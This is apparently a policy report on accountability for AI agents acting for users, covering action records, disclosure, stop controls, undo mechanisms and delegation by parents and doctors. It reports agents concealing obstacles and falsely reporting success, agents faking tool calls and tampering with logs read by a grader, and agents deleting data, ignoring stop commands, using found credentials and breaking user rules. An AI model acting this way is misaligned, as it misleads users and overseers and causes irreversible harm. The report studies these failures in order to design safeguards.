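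Other studies have found similar behaviour. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave agents tasks they couldn't properly complete, for example by disabling the tool for reading a file. According to Smyth and colleagues' summary, the agents concealed the obstacle and reported success. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of research agents in which about 80% of the inspected cases contained invented or invalid experimental results.

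The false claims are often plausible. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it collected overstated success. One agent had to replace text boxes with a drop-down list. It changed one component, checked that the software still built, and reported "All changes are in place", but two other controls on the same page still used text boxes.

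These rates probably don't apply to everyday errands. Smyth and colleagues designed long, tedious tasks because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and companies have since released newer models. Most of the evidence also comes from software and research work. Still, comparing 30 pages of policy terms is tedious too, and an agent that reads only the summaries can still claim to have compared the full terms.

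### A complete record for the insurance case

The invented example below shows the action record that the harness might write in the insurance case. It would begin with the user's account, the model and harness versions, and any payment the provider receives from the sale.

| Time, 24 November | Action | Permission | Information received or sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Received request | None needed | "Find the same cover for less and switch" |
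| 09:03 | Opened renewal letter | Standing rule: reading email allowed | Renewal price £412 |
| 09:04 | Opened old policy | Same rule | Flood covered; deductible £250 |
| 09:07 | Requested three quotes | Standing rule: sharing address with insurers allowed | £398, £371 and £316 |
| 09:09 | Opened summary of £316 policy | Standing rule: browsing allowed | Flood not covered; deductible £500 |
| 09:10 | Bought £316 policy | Standing rule: insurance payments up to £450 allowed; user not asked | Insurer's receipt; right to cancel ends 8 December |
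| 09:11 | Cancelled old policy | Standing rule: cancellations allowed; user not asked | Old insurer's confirmation; cover ends 30 November |
| 09:12 | Sent closing message | None needed | "You now have the same cover for £96 less" |

The saving in the last row is correct, but the claim about cover is false. Three minutes earlier, the model had received the information needed to see this. The user had authorised only a policy with the same cover, but a check of standing rules alone would have passed the payment because it was within the spending limit. The record also shows that the agent never opened the full terms of the policy it bought or of the two new policies it rejected.

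The record doesn't establish why the agent chose this policy. It may have given too much weight to the price, or lost track of the flood cover. But if the harness saved exactly what the model received, an investigator could later test a stated reason by running the choice again with one change, such as moving the line about flood cover to the top of the page.

Each figure should link to a saved copy of the page it came from. *Beyond fabrication* distinguishes numbers that an agent invented from real numbers that it attached to the wrong thing. If the agent had reported the £250 deductible as part of the new policy, the number would have looked genuine, and only the link would have shown that it came from the old policy.

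The agent must also be unable to edit the record. Smyth and colleagues describe a security incident in which OpenAI's agents expected a grader to read their logs and experimented with tampering. At least 96 of about 1,300 logs contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A harness that stores the record where the agent has no write access removes the easiest way to tamper with it.

The provider may still have reasons to alter a record once a customer complains. The receipts from the two insurers help because they come from outside the provider. The provider could also send the user a short code computed from the full record at the time, so that any later change would show.

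Most people don't want to read eight rows about an insurance policy, so they need a receipt that states what the agent bought, what it cost, what changed and how long they have to reverse it. In this case it could read "£316 paid. Flood cover removed. Deductible up from £250 to £500. Cancel by 8 December." The harness should build the receipt from the record, not the closing message. A model may still have to extract each policy's details from the policy documents, but checking two extracted values is easier than checking a general claim that the cover is the same.

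A complete record contains a lot of private information, so different readers should see different parts. The new insurer, for example, does not need the customer's emails. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), from the DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators, notes that data protection rules require organisations to keep traceable logs but also to use no more personal data than they need. A provider could keep the payment and permission entries for years and delete copies of unrelated emails within weeks.

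### When the agent doesn't know

An agent that can't find an answer can leave a gap or fill it with a guess. A tester can measure how often a model guesses by having it answer questions from memory. The tester counts how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

This guessing rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a correct one, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. If the first has a guessing rate of 60%, it answers 18 of the other 30 questions wrongly, so about a fifth of the answers it gives are wrong. If the second has a rate of 10%, it gives three wrong answers, or about 4% of its answers. Both models answer the same number of questions correctly, but the second one's answers are far more reliable.

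An agent can look things up, so it may make far fewer errors on a real task than on a test of memory. But a model that tends to guess may also guess when a search fails. On the school form, the honest entry might be "no allergy found in emails since January". An agent that writes "no allergies" is making a medical claim that its incomplete search doesn't support.

A useful disclosure names the doubtful item and affects what the agent can do next. General warnings such as "AI can make mistakes" don't help, because they appear on right and wrong answers alike. Before a purchase, the agent could mark each condition the user cares about as "confirmed", "contradicted" or "not found", with a link to the source. The harness would then block the purchase unless every condition was marked "confirmed". The model might still mark something as confirmed when it isn't, but it would have to link to a page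 that someone can check.

A provider should also test whether an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an agent describes 1,000 renewals as "very likely appropriate" and doctors reject 200 of them, the provider should change the wording or stop displaying it.

### Whether anyone reads the disclosures

A common objection is that disclosure moves work and blame onto users. The agent was supposed to save them from reading long documents, but the provider publishes one, the user clicks past it, and when something goes wrong, the provider replies that the information was there.

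Disclosure alone may not protect users. The European Commission does not count a notice in the terms of use as adequate disclosure, partly because users often don't read them, and it warns that people stop noticing banners they see too often. The DRCF points out that an agent can compare offers, accept terms and pay so quickly that the user has little chance to follow. Even people who read a disclosure may be unable to act on it. For example, a patient told that an AI handled a prescription renewal still doesn't know whether the renewal was safe.

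The usual argument is that records can be useful even if few people read them. Suppose an agent switches 10,000 households to new insurers and 200 of them lose flood cover without having agreed to it. If 2% of users open their records, about four of the affected households could notice. An auditor with access to all the records could search for every switch in which flood cover went from "covered" to "not covered" and find all 200 in an afternoon. The provider could then contact those households before the next flood.

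Records also matter to the few people who end up in a dispute. A household with a flooded kitchen and no cover would have to show what it had asked for and what the agent had seen. Without a record, it has only the closing message, which described the cover as the same. The law may give people a right to an explanation, but one written months later by the company they are complaining about is much weaker evidence than a log from the day.

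This reply works only if someone has both the duty to search the records and the power to act on what they find. Providers hold the records but have little reason to search them for their own mistakes. A regulator could require providers to check for known errors and to let outside auditors run their own searches. It should also make clear that giving users access to a record doesn't count as getting their consent, because otherwise providers could use each new disclosure as another defence.

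Users should only have to read that they are dealing with an AI, what a consequential action will change, and how to reverse it. These disclosures are short, and users see them in time to act on them. Test reports and full action records are better suited to clinics, auditors and courts, which employ people to read them.

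## Stopping an agent and undoing what it did

A user can recover from an agent's mistake only if they notice it in time, have a working way to interrupt the agent, and can restore the earlier state. For example, a receipt that says "Cancel by 8 December" protects a household only if someone reads it before then and the insurer accepts the cancellation.

A user may be able to watch an agent, stop it, or undo its actions, but not all three. Someone watching an agent delete files may have no stop button within reach, or the button may not work. Stopping the agent doesn't restore files it has already deleted, but a user with a good backup can recover them even without stopping the agent.

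### A study of 695 incidents

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) analyses 695 incidents in which an AI agent failed someone who was using or dealing with it. The incidents come from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository (2,249 records) and the AI Incident Database (1,505 records). The researchers' searches produced 950 candidates, and they excluded 255, for example because the system wasn't an agent or nothing had gone wrong. They also checked 280 records that their searches had passed over and found 23 more that qualified. At that rate, the study missed a couple of hundred incidents in the two collections.

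Two researchers drafted categories from 200 of the incidents and revised them over more than sixteen rounds. They then coded 139 incidents separately to check their consistency, mostly agreed, and divided the rest between them. They identified 12 failure modes across three stages, and one incident could involve several modes.

The researchers coded an incident as low autonomy if a person took part in each of the agent's actions, and as high autonomy if the agent took the lead while the person delegated, approved or watched. They coded 453 incidents as low autonomy and 242 as high.

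| Stage | Failure mode | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | People don't know it is an AI, or what role it has | 63 | 25 |
| | People can't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| | Users can't see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 |
| | Users can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 |
| | The agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 170 | 91 |
| When something goes wrong | Nobody notices the error before it has effects | 114 | 38 |
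| | Someone sees the error but has no time to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 25 | 17 |
| | Nobody can undo or repair the result | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | The agent's behaviour drifts | 43 | 13 |
| | Old permissions carry over into new activities | 16 | 28 |
| | Users become dependent on the agent | 49 | 5 |

The table counts reported incidents. Nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble, so it can't show how likely a failure is, or whether low autonomy is more dangerous than high. Wang and colleagues warn that public records may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so comparing the two columns partly compares old systems with new ones. Many of the low-autonomy cases involve chatbots such as Bing Chat, which did little besides chat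 with users.

Someone noticed the error too late to stop it in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents, compared with 1% of the low-autonomy ones. This makes sense, because an agent working alone can finish before its user looks.

The study's main finding is that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how a company or user deploys an agent, not just on the model. If the Operator agent that bought Geoffrey Fowler's eggs had only been able to report prices, the same model would have returned a list. The researchers inferred the finding from a close reading of incidents and didn't run one model in two set-ups. But it is very plausible, because stop buttons, logins and recycle bins are outside the model.

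Wang and colleagues argue that lowering autonomy changes how an agent fails rather than whether it fails, since all 12 failure modes occurred at both levels of autonomy. Their data can't support this, because every mode could occur at both levels even if lower autonomy made failures ten times rarer.

### An agent that wouldn't stop

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, was testing OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on a Mac mini and took messages from her phone. Willison (2026) reproduces her account. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from an inbox, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox for weeks, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

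Yue's real inbox was much larger. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the harness replaces older text with a shorter version, which is called compaction. Yue says her instruction to wait was lost during compaction. The agent then began clearing the inbox.

Yue noticed while this was happening. Her screenshot shows that at 6:00 pm she asked what was going on, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told the agent to stop. It kept executing commands, so she had to run to the Mac mini and end the processes there.

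It is less clear whether Yue could restore the emails. Wang and colleagues write that the agent "irreversibly deleted" more than 200 of them, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete. The screenshot shows a command to "trash" old messages, and Gmail keeps deleted messages in the Trash for 30 days, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. If the agent only moved the emails to the Trash, she could probably have recovered most of them.

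The simplest protection would have been a login that could read email but not delete it, since Yue had asked only for suggestions. A rule in the harness that blocked deletions without approval would also have survived compaction. Afterwards the agent saved a rule to its memory that it must show a plan and get approval before acting, but this is weaker protection because it depends on the model following the rule.

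The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of good results gave no evidence of how the agent would behave after compaction. A better trial would have used a copy of the full inbox.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

In 2026, an agent from the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found a login token on the user's computer, which it used to delete the database with a single command. The deletion took about nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

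No one could realistically have noticed and interrupted the agent in nine seconds, and even a perfect stop button would have made no difference once the command had gone out. The protection had to come from limits on the token or from Railway, which hosted the database.

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, reports that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but its set-up process didn't make clear which one to choose. The founder of PocketOS wrote, in a post copied on Readwise, that the company had created the token for routine work on web domains and would never have stored it if it had known the token could delete live data.

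The founder also wrote that Railway kept the database's backups in the same storage volume as the database, so the deletion removed both. The newest backup PocketOS could recover on its own was three months old. Railway, which keeps separate disaster backups at another site, later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable.

This incident supports the Carnegie Mellon finding better than most. If someone had deleted the same volume through Railway's website, the company would have waited 48 hours before erasing it, and the customer could have undone the deletion with a click. The agent used Railway's programming interface, which erased the volume immediately. The same delay there would have let the customer avoid a 30-hour outage. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface and to the deletion of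 backups.

Tom's Hardware describes a similar case in which Claude Code ran a "destroy" command in Terraform, a tool for managing cloud systems. The command deleted a database with 2.5 years of records and the snapshots the owner had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data in about a day. In both cases the owner had backups, but the agent's permissions let it delete them too.

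### Fifteen years of photographs

Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. It instead deleted a folder holding about 15 years of family photographs, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that there were more than 15,000 photographs. Futurism quotes a message from the agent admitting that its script had deleted a folder it thought was empty.

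Davidov couldn't see which files the agent was removing, so he couldn't interrupt it. The agent's admission was useful, but it came after the deletion. The photographs were also hard to restore, because the agent had used a command that bypasses the Trash, and the usual recovery tools failed. Apple's support staff helped Davidov get the files back through an iCloud recovery feature.

A safer command would have prevented the loss. The standard command for removing an empty folder fails if the folder contains anything. The agent had wrongly concluded that the folder was empty, and it used a command that deletes a folder with all its contents. A provider could block that command in the harness and give the agent a tool that moves files to the Trash instead.

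Some of these losses were less permanent than early reports suggested. Davidov and PocketOS both recovered their data with help from another company, through systems they hadn't set up for that purpose. Users can't count on recovering data this way. When Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's entire drive partition while clearing one project's temporary files, attempts to recover the data largely failed, according to Wang and colleagues.

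### Making a stop work

A stop control should end the harness's loop directly, without relying on the model to respond correctly to a message. In many of the incidents Wang and colleagues studied, people regained control only by means outside the product. In one, police entered a German man's apartment and unplugged an Amazon Alexa that was playing music at 2 am, because he couldn't stop it from his phone.

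Soon after Yue's post, OpenClaw's developers added phrases such as "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list of messages that end the current run, according to the release notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026). This suggests that the earlier version had passed Yue's messages to the model like any others. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now includes all three of her stop messages in the list.

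This is an improvement, but the stop phrase has to be the whole message. "Stop deleting my emails" isn't on the list, so by default OpenClaw passes it to the model as guidance for the task in progress. Someone watching their inbox disappear shouldn't have to remember the right words, so a stop button would be better.

Stopping an agent should also stop everything it has started. To end a background process in OpenClaw, the user has to ask the agent to run another command, which is little help if the agent isn't responding. In June 2026 the Openclaw Newsletter (2026) listed a fix for a fault that made the stop command do nothing during a long compaction started by the user. A user who tested the command at any other time might have missed the fault.

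The stop control also needs to check who is using it. OSV's security advisory *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026) reports that unauthorised people could trigger OpenClaw's stop phrases. A wrongful stop usually does less harm than a failure to stop, but stopping halfway can be dangerous. If an agent has cancelled an old insurance policy and not yet bought the new one, a stop leaves the household without cover. The harness should therefore complete steps in a safe order, in this case buying the new policy before cancelling the old one, and tell the user after a stop which steps are finished.

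Revoking the agent's permissions is a second way to stop it, and it works even when the computer running the agent is out of reach. If Yue could have used her phone to revoke the agent's access to her email, the deletions would have stopped no matter what the agent did next. Railway's newer connection for AI tools issues short-lived logins and lets the user choose which projects each tool may access.

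An agent needs its own login so that the user can easily stop it. If they share a password, the user has to lock themselves out to stop the agent. Sharing access can also defeat other safeguards. Wang and colleagues describe an Amazon agent, Kiro, that inherited an engineer's elevated access and so bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes. It then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

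Revoking an agent's access doesn't erase what it has already read or copied. Microsoft Copilot, for example, kept returning cached material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private.

### Limiting the damage before anyone reacts

The damage an agent does before it stops depends on its speed and on how long people take to react. If it performs *r* harmful actions a minute, the user notices after *n* minutes, and stopping it takes another *s* minutes, the number of harmful actions is

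*r* × (*n* + *s*)

Suppose an agent deletes 40 emails a minute, and the user notices after two minutes but takes three more to reach the computer. The agent deletes 200 emails. A stop button that the user can press as soon as they notice would reduce this to 80. A cap could pause the agent after 20 deletions, even if the user is asleep.

Spending caps work the same way. They limit how much a user can lose before someone checks, as long as they cover total spending and the model can't raise them, but they don't recover money already spent.

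PocketOS's agent did all the damage with one action, so neither a cap on the number of actions nor a faster stop would have helped. Actions that can do this much damage need a delay or a way to undo them. Railway's website, for example, collects changes into a list for the user to review and applies them only after the user confirms. An email agent could likewise save its messages as drafts, or the harness could hold each outgoing message for ten minutes.

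Delaying a deletion helps only if someone notices in time, and a family might not open an old photo folder for a year. When the service schedules a large deletion, it should therefore notify the owner through a channel the agent can't use or mute.

Recycle bins and backups give people more time to undo a deletion, provided the agent can't empty the bin or delete the backup. The backup should require a login the agent doesn't have. The owner should also practise restoring from it, since PocketOS learned only after the deletion that its latest usable copy was three months old. Even a good backup won't include changes made after the last copy.

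### Messages, payments and medicines

Most of these mechanisms come from computing, where restoring a file undoes the change to it. They work less well once an action has affected another person.

| Mechanism | Sent message | Payment | Dispensed medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop control or revoked access | Prevents further messages | Prevents further payments | Prevents further renewals |
| Draft or delay | Works until the message goes out | Works until the payment goes out | Works until the pharmacy hands over the drug |
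| Recycle bin or backup | Restores the sender's copy only | Restores the records, not the money | Restores the records only |
| Cap | Limits the number of recipients | Limits the loss | Limits the quantity |

A short delay before sending is the best protection against mistaken messages. Ten minutes is enough to catch an email to the wrong person if the user glances at the outbox, and few emails are too urgent to wait that long.

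Payments are easier to reverse, but a refund depends on the shop, the bank or the law, and some payments can't be refunded through any of them. An attacker who gained access to the controls of one trading agent got it to send 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, worth about $106,200. Nobody saw the queued instructions before the transfer. A cap or a delay on transfers to new recipients could have prevented most or all of that loss.

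With medicines, the quantity is the easiest thing to limit. If nobody has reviewed a patient's recent test results, the agent could issue a week's supply instead of three months'. The patient wouldn't run out, the doctor would have a few days to look at the results, and a mistake would involve only seven days of tablets. Even a week's supply wouldn't be safe for a drug that can do serious harm within days, so those renewals should wait for the doctor.

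An agent can also affect people who have no control over it. In one incident, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place when its user asked. An undo button for the user would not have fixed this. The booking system should have refused the request, because one member's login should not allow changes to another member's place.

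### What these controls cost

Watching an agent closely enough to interrupt it takes a lot of attention. Early users in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) describe checking logs and stepping in before things go wrong. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, points out that a system with 95% accuracy per step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If errors are independent, only 36% of such tasks finish without one (0.95^20), and a user who has to watch for errors in the other 64% has saved little time.

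Delays can also cause problems. A buyer could miss a limited-edition pair of sneakers because of a hold on payments, and a hold on prescriptions could leave a patient without tablets. Sometimes data needs to be deleted at once, such as when a company has published customers' details by mistake. A service could let people delete data immediately after confirming their identity, but only let agents schedule deletions.

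Narrow permissions make agents less useful, because an agent that can't delete anything can't finish cleaning up an inbox. They also take effort to set up, and people under time pressure will choose the broad login that always works, so providers and services should make the narrow option the default. Backups take up storage, and restoring from them takes time. PocketOS got all its data back, but its customers went without the software for 30 hours.

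An agent whose actions are reversible can work faster because it needs to ask for approval less often. For example, if it can only move emails to a recycle bin, its user could reasonably let it sort 5,000 messages without asking and check the bin later.

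## Acting for someone who decides for another

In two-step delegation, a person who has the power to decide for another uses an agent to exercise part of that power. A parent or doctor who lets an agent handle a medical form or a prescription without asking is risking someone else's health, whereas a user who lets one sort 5,000 emails that way is risking their own inbox. The agent takes its instructions from the parent or doctor, but the result affects the child or patient, who didn't choose the agent, usually can't change its settings, and may not know it exists.

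### What a parent or doctor can pass on

People can't delegate a power they don't have. A doctor recommends and prescribes treatment, but a competent adult patient decides whether to accept it, so the doctor can't delegate that decision to an agent. Parents make such decisions for a young child, but the child didn't appoint them and can't dismiss them, so the law has to set the limits that an adult would set for an ordinary agent.

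Under long-standing agency law, a human agent may delegate mechanical tasks without the principal's consent, but not tasks that call for discretion or the agent's special skill. The reason is that someone who has a power because of their judgement should use that judgement themselves. This reason also applies to parents and doctors, although they aren't agents in the strict legal sense.

Clerical acts include booking an appointment and copying a date of birth onto a form. Entrusted judgements are decisions that the law or a relationship leaves to a particular person, such as consenting to a child's treatment or telling a patient that they have cancer. A useful test is whether the result would be just as good if someone else had produced it. It doesn't matter who types a date of birth as long as it's correct, but a tick beside "I consent" isn't a parent's consent if the parent didn't decide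 to put it there, even if they would have agreed.

Some tasks that look clerical call for a person's own judgment. *The motherhood we lost to managing husbands* (Howell, 2026) reports that Marissa Mayer, a former chief executive of Yahoo, turned to an AI assistant built by her own company when a teacher asked her for three things that made her daughter special. The assistant's suggestions could all be true, but the teacher wanted to know what Mayer saw in her daughter. Mayer could use the suggestions as a prompt for her own answer, and little harm would follow if she didn't.

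The wording of a request can also turn a clerical task into one that requires judgement. *Ask Family Link makes managing parental controls easier* (Brooks, 2026) introduced Google's Ask Family Link in December. The tool lets parents adjust a child's controls by asking an assistant. A parent who asks for a nine o'clock limit has already made the decision, but one who asks for "sensible limits for a 14-year-old" wants the assistant to make it, so the assistant should propose limits and wait for the parent's approval.

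*Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself* (Landymore, 2026) describes a mother who built an AI clone with her personality and values so that her 15-year-old son could ask it for advice while she travelled for work. General advice about homework or friends seems fairly harmless. But if a boy asks such a clone whether he can go to a party, an answer in his mother's voice may sound like permission, and she may not learn of it until she gets home.

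### Best interests and the right to be heard

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child makes a child's best interests a primary consideration in official decisions about children. Under Article 18, those interests should also be parents' basic concern. Doctors generally need a parent's consent to treat a young child, but courts can overrule parents whose refusal would put the child in serious danger.

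Parents have less freedom to accept an agent's errors on a child's behalf than on their own. A parent might reasonably accept losing an occasional email in exchange for a free evening, but the free time is a much weaker reason to accept the same error rate in a record of their child's allergies.

Article 12 of the convention requires countries to guarantee children who can form their own views the right to express those views in all matters that affect them. Adults must give the views weight according to the child's age and maturity. This gives children a right to be heard but not to decide. The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it, so it isn't binding there.

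Older children can make some decisions themselves. In England, the 1985 *Gillick* case established that a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment if they understand it well enough. In California, minors aged 12 or over can consent to some kinds of care, including treatment for sexually transmitted infections.

An agent can easily leave the child out by accident. A parent filling in a form at home may ask the child, "Are you still taking those hay fever tablets?" If an agent finishes the form in a minute while the child is at school, the parent has no occasion to ask. A provider could still involve an older child by sending them the draft. The household assistant Ohai can already assign tasks to children and send reminders, according to the company's guide *Summer Camp Prep, Solved* (2026).

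### The school form, field by field

In the school form case, the agent missed a letter about a penicillin allergy, ticked yes to emergency treatment and signed in the parent's name. The table shows how the agent could have helped without making the parent's decisions.

| Field | What the agent may do | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Name, date of birth, address, family doctor | Fill it in from known records | Parent checks it |
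| Allergies and medicines | Suggest entries, with the source and date of each | Parent confirms them, with the child if old enough |
| Permission for staff to give painkillers or agree to emergency treatment | Show the question beside the relevant facts | Parent chooses, starting from an empty box |
| Permission to share health information | Explain who would receive it | Parent chooses, after hearing the child's view |
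| Care that an adolescent lawfully arranged alone | Leave it out | Adolescent decides whether to tell the school |
| Signature | Nothing | Parent signs after seeing the finished form |

The consent box should start empty because people readily approve what an agent has already proposed. Leaving it empty for a few hours does little harm, since doctors can generally treat a child without consent when waiting would endanger the child.

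A parent could also decide once for many forms. If they tell the agent, "I agree to emergency treatment on any school trip," the agent that later ticks the box is copying their decision rather than predicting it. This works only while the question stays the same, so if a new form also asks about blood transfusions, the agent should ask the parent.

The parent still has to make their own decision, even though the form lets school staff agree to treatment. A teacher on the trip can see the child, hear what the child wants and question the doctor, and has to answer for the decision afterwards. An AI agent working from old emails can do none of this. Even a teacher can agree to treatment only if the parent has decided to hand over that power, and the agent skipped that step.

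According to their makers, some family assistants stop at roughly the right point. Norton's *Family Assistant* fills in permission slips and then waits for the parent, who must approve every message, payment and booking. Ohai responds to a photo of a camp medical form by creating a reminder for the parent to complete it. Norton's approach saves more work, but its advertisement shows one notice covering both a signature and a $25 fee, with an option to review the form first. Parents should have to review a medical form before they approve it.

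Adolescent confidentiality limits parents as well as their agents. Suppose a 15-year-old in California gets treatment for an infection without telling her parents. US health privacy rules generally leave her in control of those records, although state law may let a clinician inform a parent. If her father's agent can search the family's pharmacy account, it might find the prescription and list it under "current medicines" on a school form. Her father and her school would then learn what the clinic had kept from them.

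Leaving the medicine out is risky because the information might matter in an emergency. A school could solve this by giving older pupils a private way to tell the nurse. Providers should also exclude an adolescent's health accounts from a parent's searches by default.

### How families use agents

Jesse Genet, a mother of seven, runs one of the best-documented households with AI agents. Moneywise's *‘Mommy is talking to her robot’* retells a profile of Genet from The Cut. One agent, Claire, orders groceries and once bought a book for a child before a family holiday. Another writes homeschooling lesson plans and adjusts them after Genet's voice notes. Genet let Claire into her inbox on the condition that it never send anything in her name. When Genet grumbled about having to write a message, Claire broke the rule and sent one.

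This was overreach even if the email was perfect. If the message had gone to a child's doctor, the child could have suffered the consequences. Genet's household is also unusual. She is a former startup chief executive who has spent an estimated $2,000 to $3,000 a month on computing, so her experience is weak evidence of how agents would work for most families.

Surveys cover more people but are mostly about advice. *AI and Parenting*, an April 2026 survey of 1,004 US parents by Lurie Children's Hospital, found that 81% had used AI for parenting tasks, most often for health information. Half said they always double-check its parenting advice, and 9% said they never do. But 31% had followed AI over their own instincts, and 30% of that group (about 9% of all parents surveyed) had done so on a health question. The survey didn't measure whether the AI or the parent was right, so these decisions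 weren't necessarily bad.

Smaller studies suggest that parents are more careful when the stakes are high. *Is it a Reliable Guide* (Erol and Erol, 2026) collected written answers from 30 parents of young children in Türkiye. The parents generally weighed AI suggestions against their own experience and professional advice. One used AI to interpret test results while waiting for a doctor's appointment. In *Experiences of Primiparous Mothers Using ChatGPT for Breastfeeding and Infant Care*, a mother whose baby had severe allergies relied on experts instead of ChatGPT.

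In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults how much of various tasks they would hand to an AI agent. Participants chose full automation in 25.3% of responses about communication and 10.4% of those about medicine and physical health. Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of wanting more automation. Expected effects on other people's well-being made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for trust, savings and other factors.

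If this holds for real agents, providers can't count on users to be more cautious when someone else bears the risk, and would need stricter defaults for those tasks. However, the scenarios were hypothetical. People who worried about others may also have trusted the agent less, in which case adjusting for trust would hide their caution.

The evidence on agents that act for parents is thin. Some studies, such as *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025), ask families to imagine future products. *A Human-Centred AI System for Multi-Actor Planning and Collaboration in Family Learning* (2026), a field study of a learning planner, found clearer coordination but covered only 11 families. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often a family agent leaves an allergy off a form. Researchers could measure this fairly cheaply by giving agents invented inboxes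 in which a letter mentioning the allergy is buried among other messages.

### Children's privacy in the United States

The main US law on children's data online is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which covers children under 13. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with its amended rules, according to the National Law Review. They now need a parent's separate consent before sharing a child's data with third parties, unless the sharing is "integral" to the service. Davis Polk's *FTC prioritizes COPPA enforcement* explains that sharing data for advertising or to train AI doesn't count as integral. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Finnegan.

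These rules leave a large gap for family agents. COPPA covers data that a service collects from children, while the data in a child's medical form comes from the parent who uploads it. Norton promises never to share or sell a family's chats or use them to train AI, but families rely on that promise and general consumer law for this protection.

Agents could also undermine the consent that COPPA does require. Companies must use a method reasonably designed to ensure that the person consenting is the child's parent. If a company emails its consent request and the parent's agent clicks "I agree" while clearing the inbox, the parent hasn't made the decision. Agents should treat these requests like the consent box on the school form.

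### What a doctor can hand over

A person with a non-delegable legal duty can hire someone else to do the work but remains liable. In 2013, the UK Supreme Court held that an education authority could owe such a duty to a pupil who suffered a brain injury in a swimming lesson run by a contractor.

A non-delegable judgement is stricter because the person must make the decision as well as answer for it. Much of medicine doesn't require this. Nurses have long given flu vaccines under standing orders that a doctor signed in advance. The doctor's judgement goes into the order, which defines who qualifies and when the nurse must stop and call.

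A standing rule for renewing prescriptions resembles such an order, so it isn't wrong in itself for an agent to apply it. But a nurse can notice that a patient looks ill, while the agent in the prescription case had seen only part of the record. The doctor therefore has to judge whether the agent can recognise patients who don't fit the rule. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* similarly holds clinicians responsible for their clinical decisions and the tools they select.

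Telling someone they have cancer is harder to specify in an order, because the doctor has to judge how much the patient wants to know and respond to how they take the news. US patients can often read a result online before the doctor calls, so the doctor may not control when they find out. An agent could still help by booking the call quickly and drafting a plain summary, but it shouldn't announce the diagnosis just because the lab result has arrived.

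### Consent to the use of AI

*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* points out that "consent for medical AI" can mean several things. A patient may consent to a treatment, and may need to know about the AI's role for that consent to be properly informed. There must also be a lawful basis for processing the patient's data. Agreeing to take blood-pressure tablets doesn't give a company's agent permission to read the patient's whole record.

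Informed consent requires doctors to disclose what is material, which roughly means what a reasonable patient would consider important. Doctors don't need to disclose that they use a spelling checker, but they probably do need to disclose that an agent decides whether to renew a drug without a doctor reviewing the decision.

Health professionals disagree about when to ask patients for consent to the use of AI. In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, some said patients need to consent only if an AI recommendation takes effect without human oversight. Others wanted consent every time, partly so that patients could ask questions. One respondent wondered whether patients who refused would go without treatment.

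A bioinformatician in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* asked whether surgeons should also need permission for each type of suture. The comparison works for tools a doctor uses while deciding, but it is weaker for an agent that acts alone, because the patient agreed to rely on the doctor's judgement, not the agent's.

If a patient doesn't want an AI agent to handle a prescription renewal, the doctor can renew the drug by hand. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends respecting a refusal when a reasonable alternative exists, without subjecting the patient to unjustified delay or worse care. A clinic could manage the extra work if 20 of its 1,000 patients opted out, but this would be much harder if it had already cut its staff on the assumption that nobody would.

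### Laws on telling patients

California's AB 3030 requires clinics to add a notice to messages that generative AI writes about a patient's clinical information. The notice must include a disclaimer that AI generated the message and clear instructions for reaching a person (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). Clinics don't need the notice if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message. Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI* (2024) adds that messages about scheduling and billing are also exempt, which matches the distinction between clerical acts and judgements.

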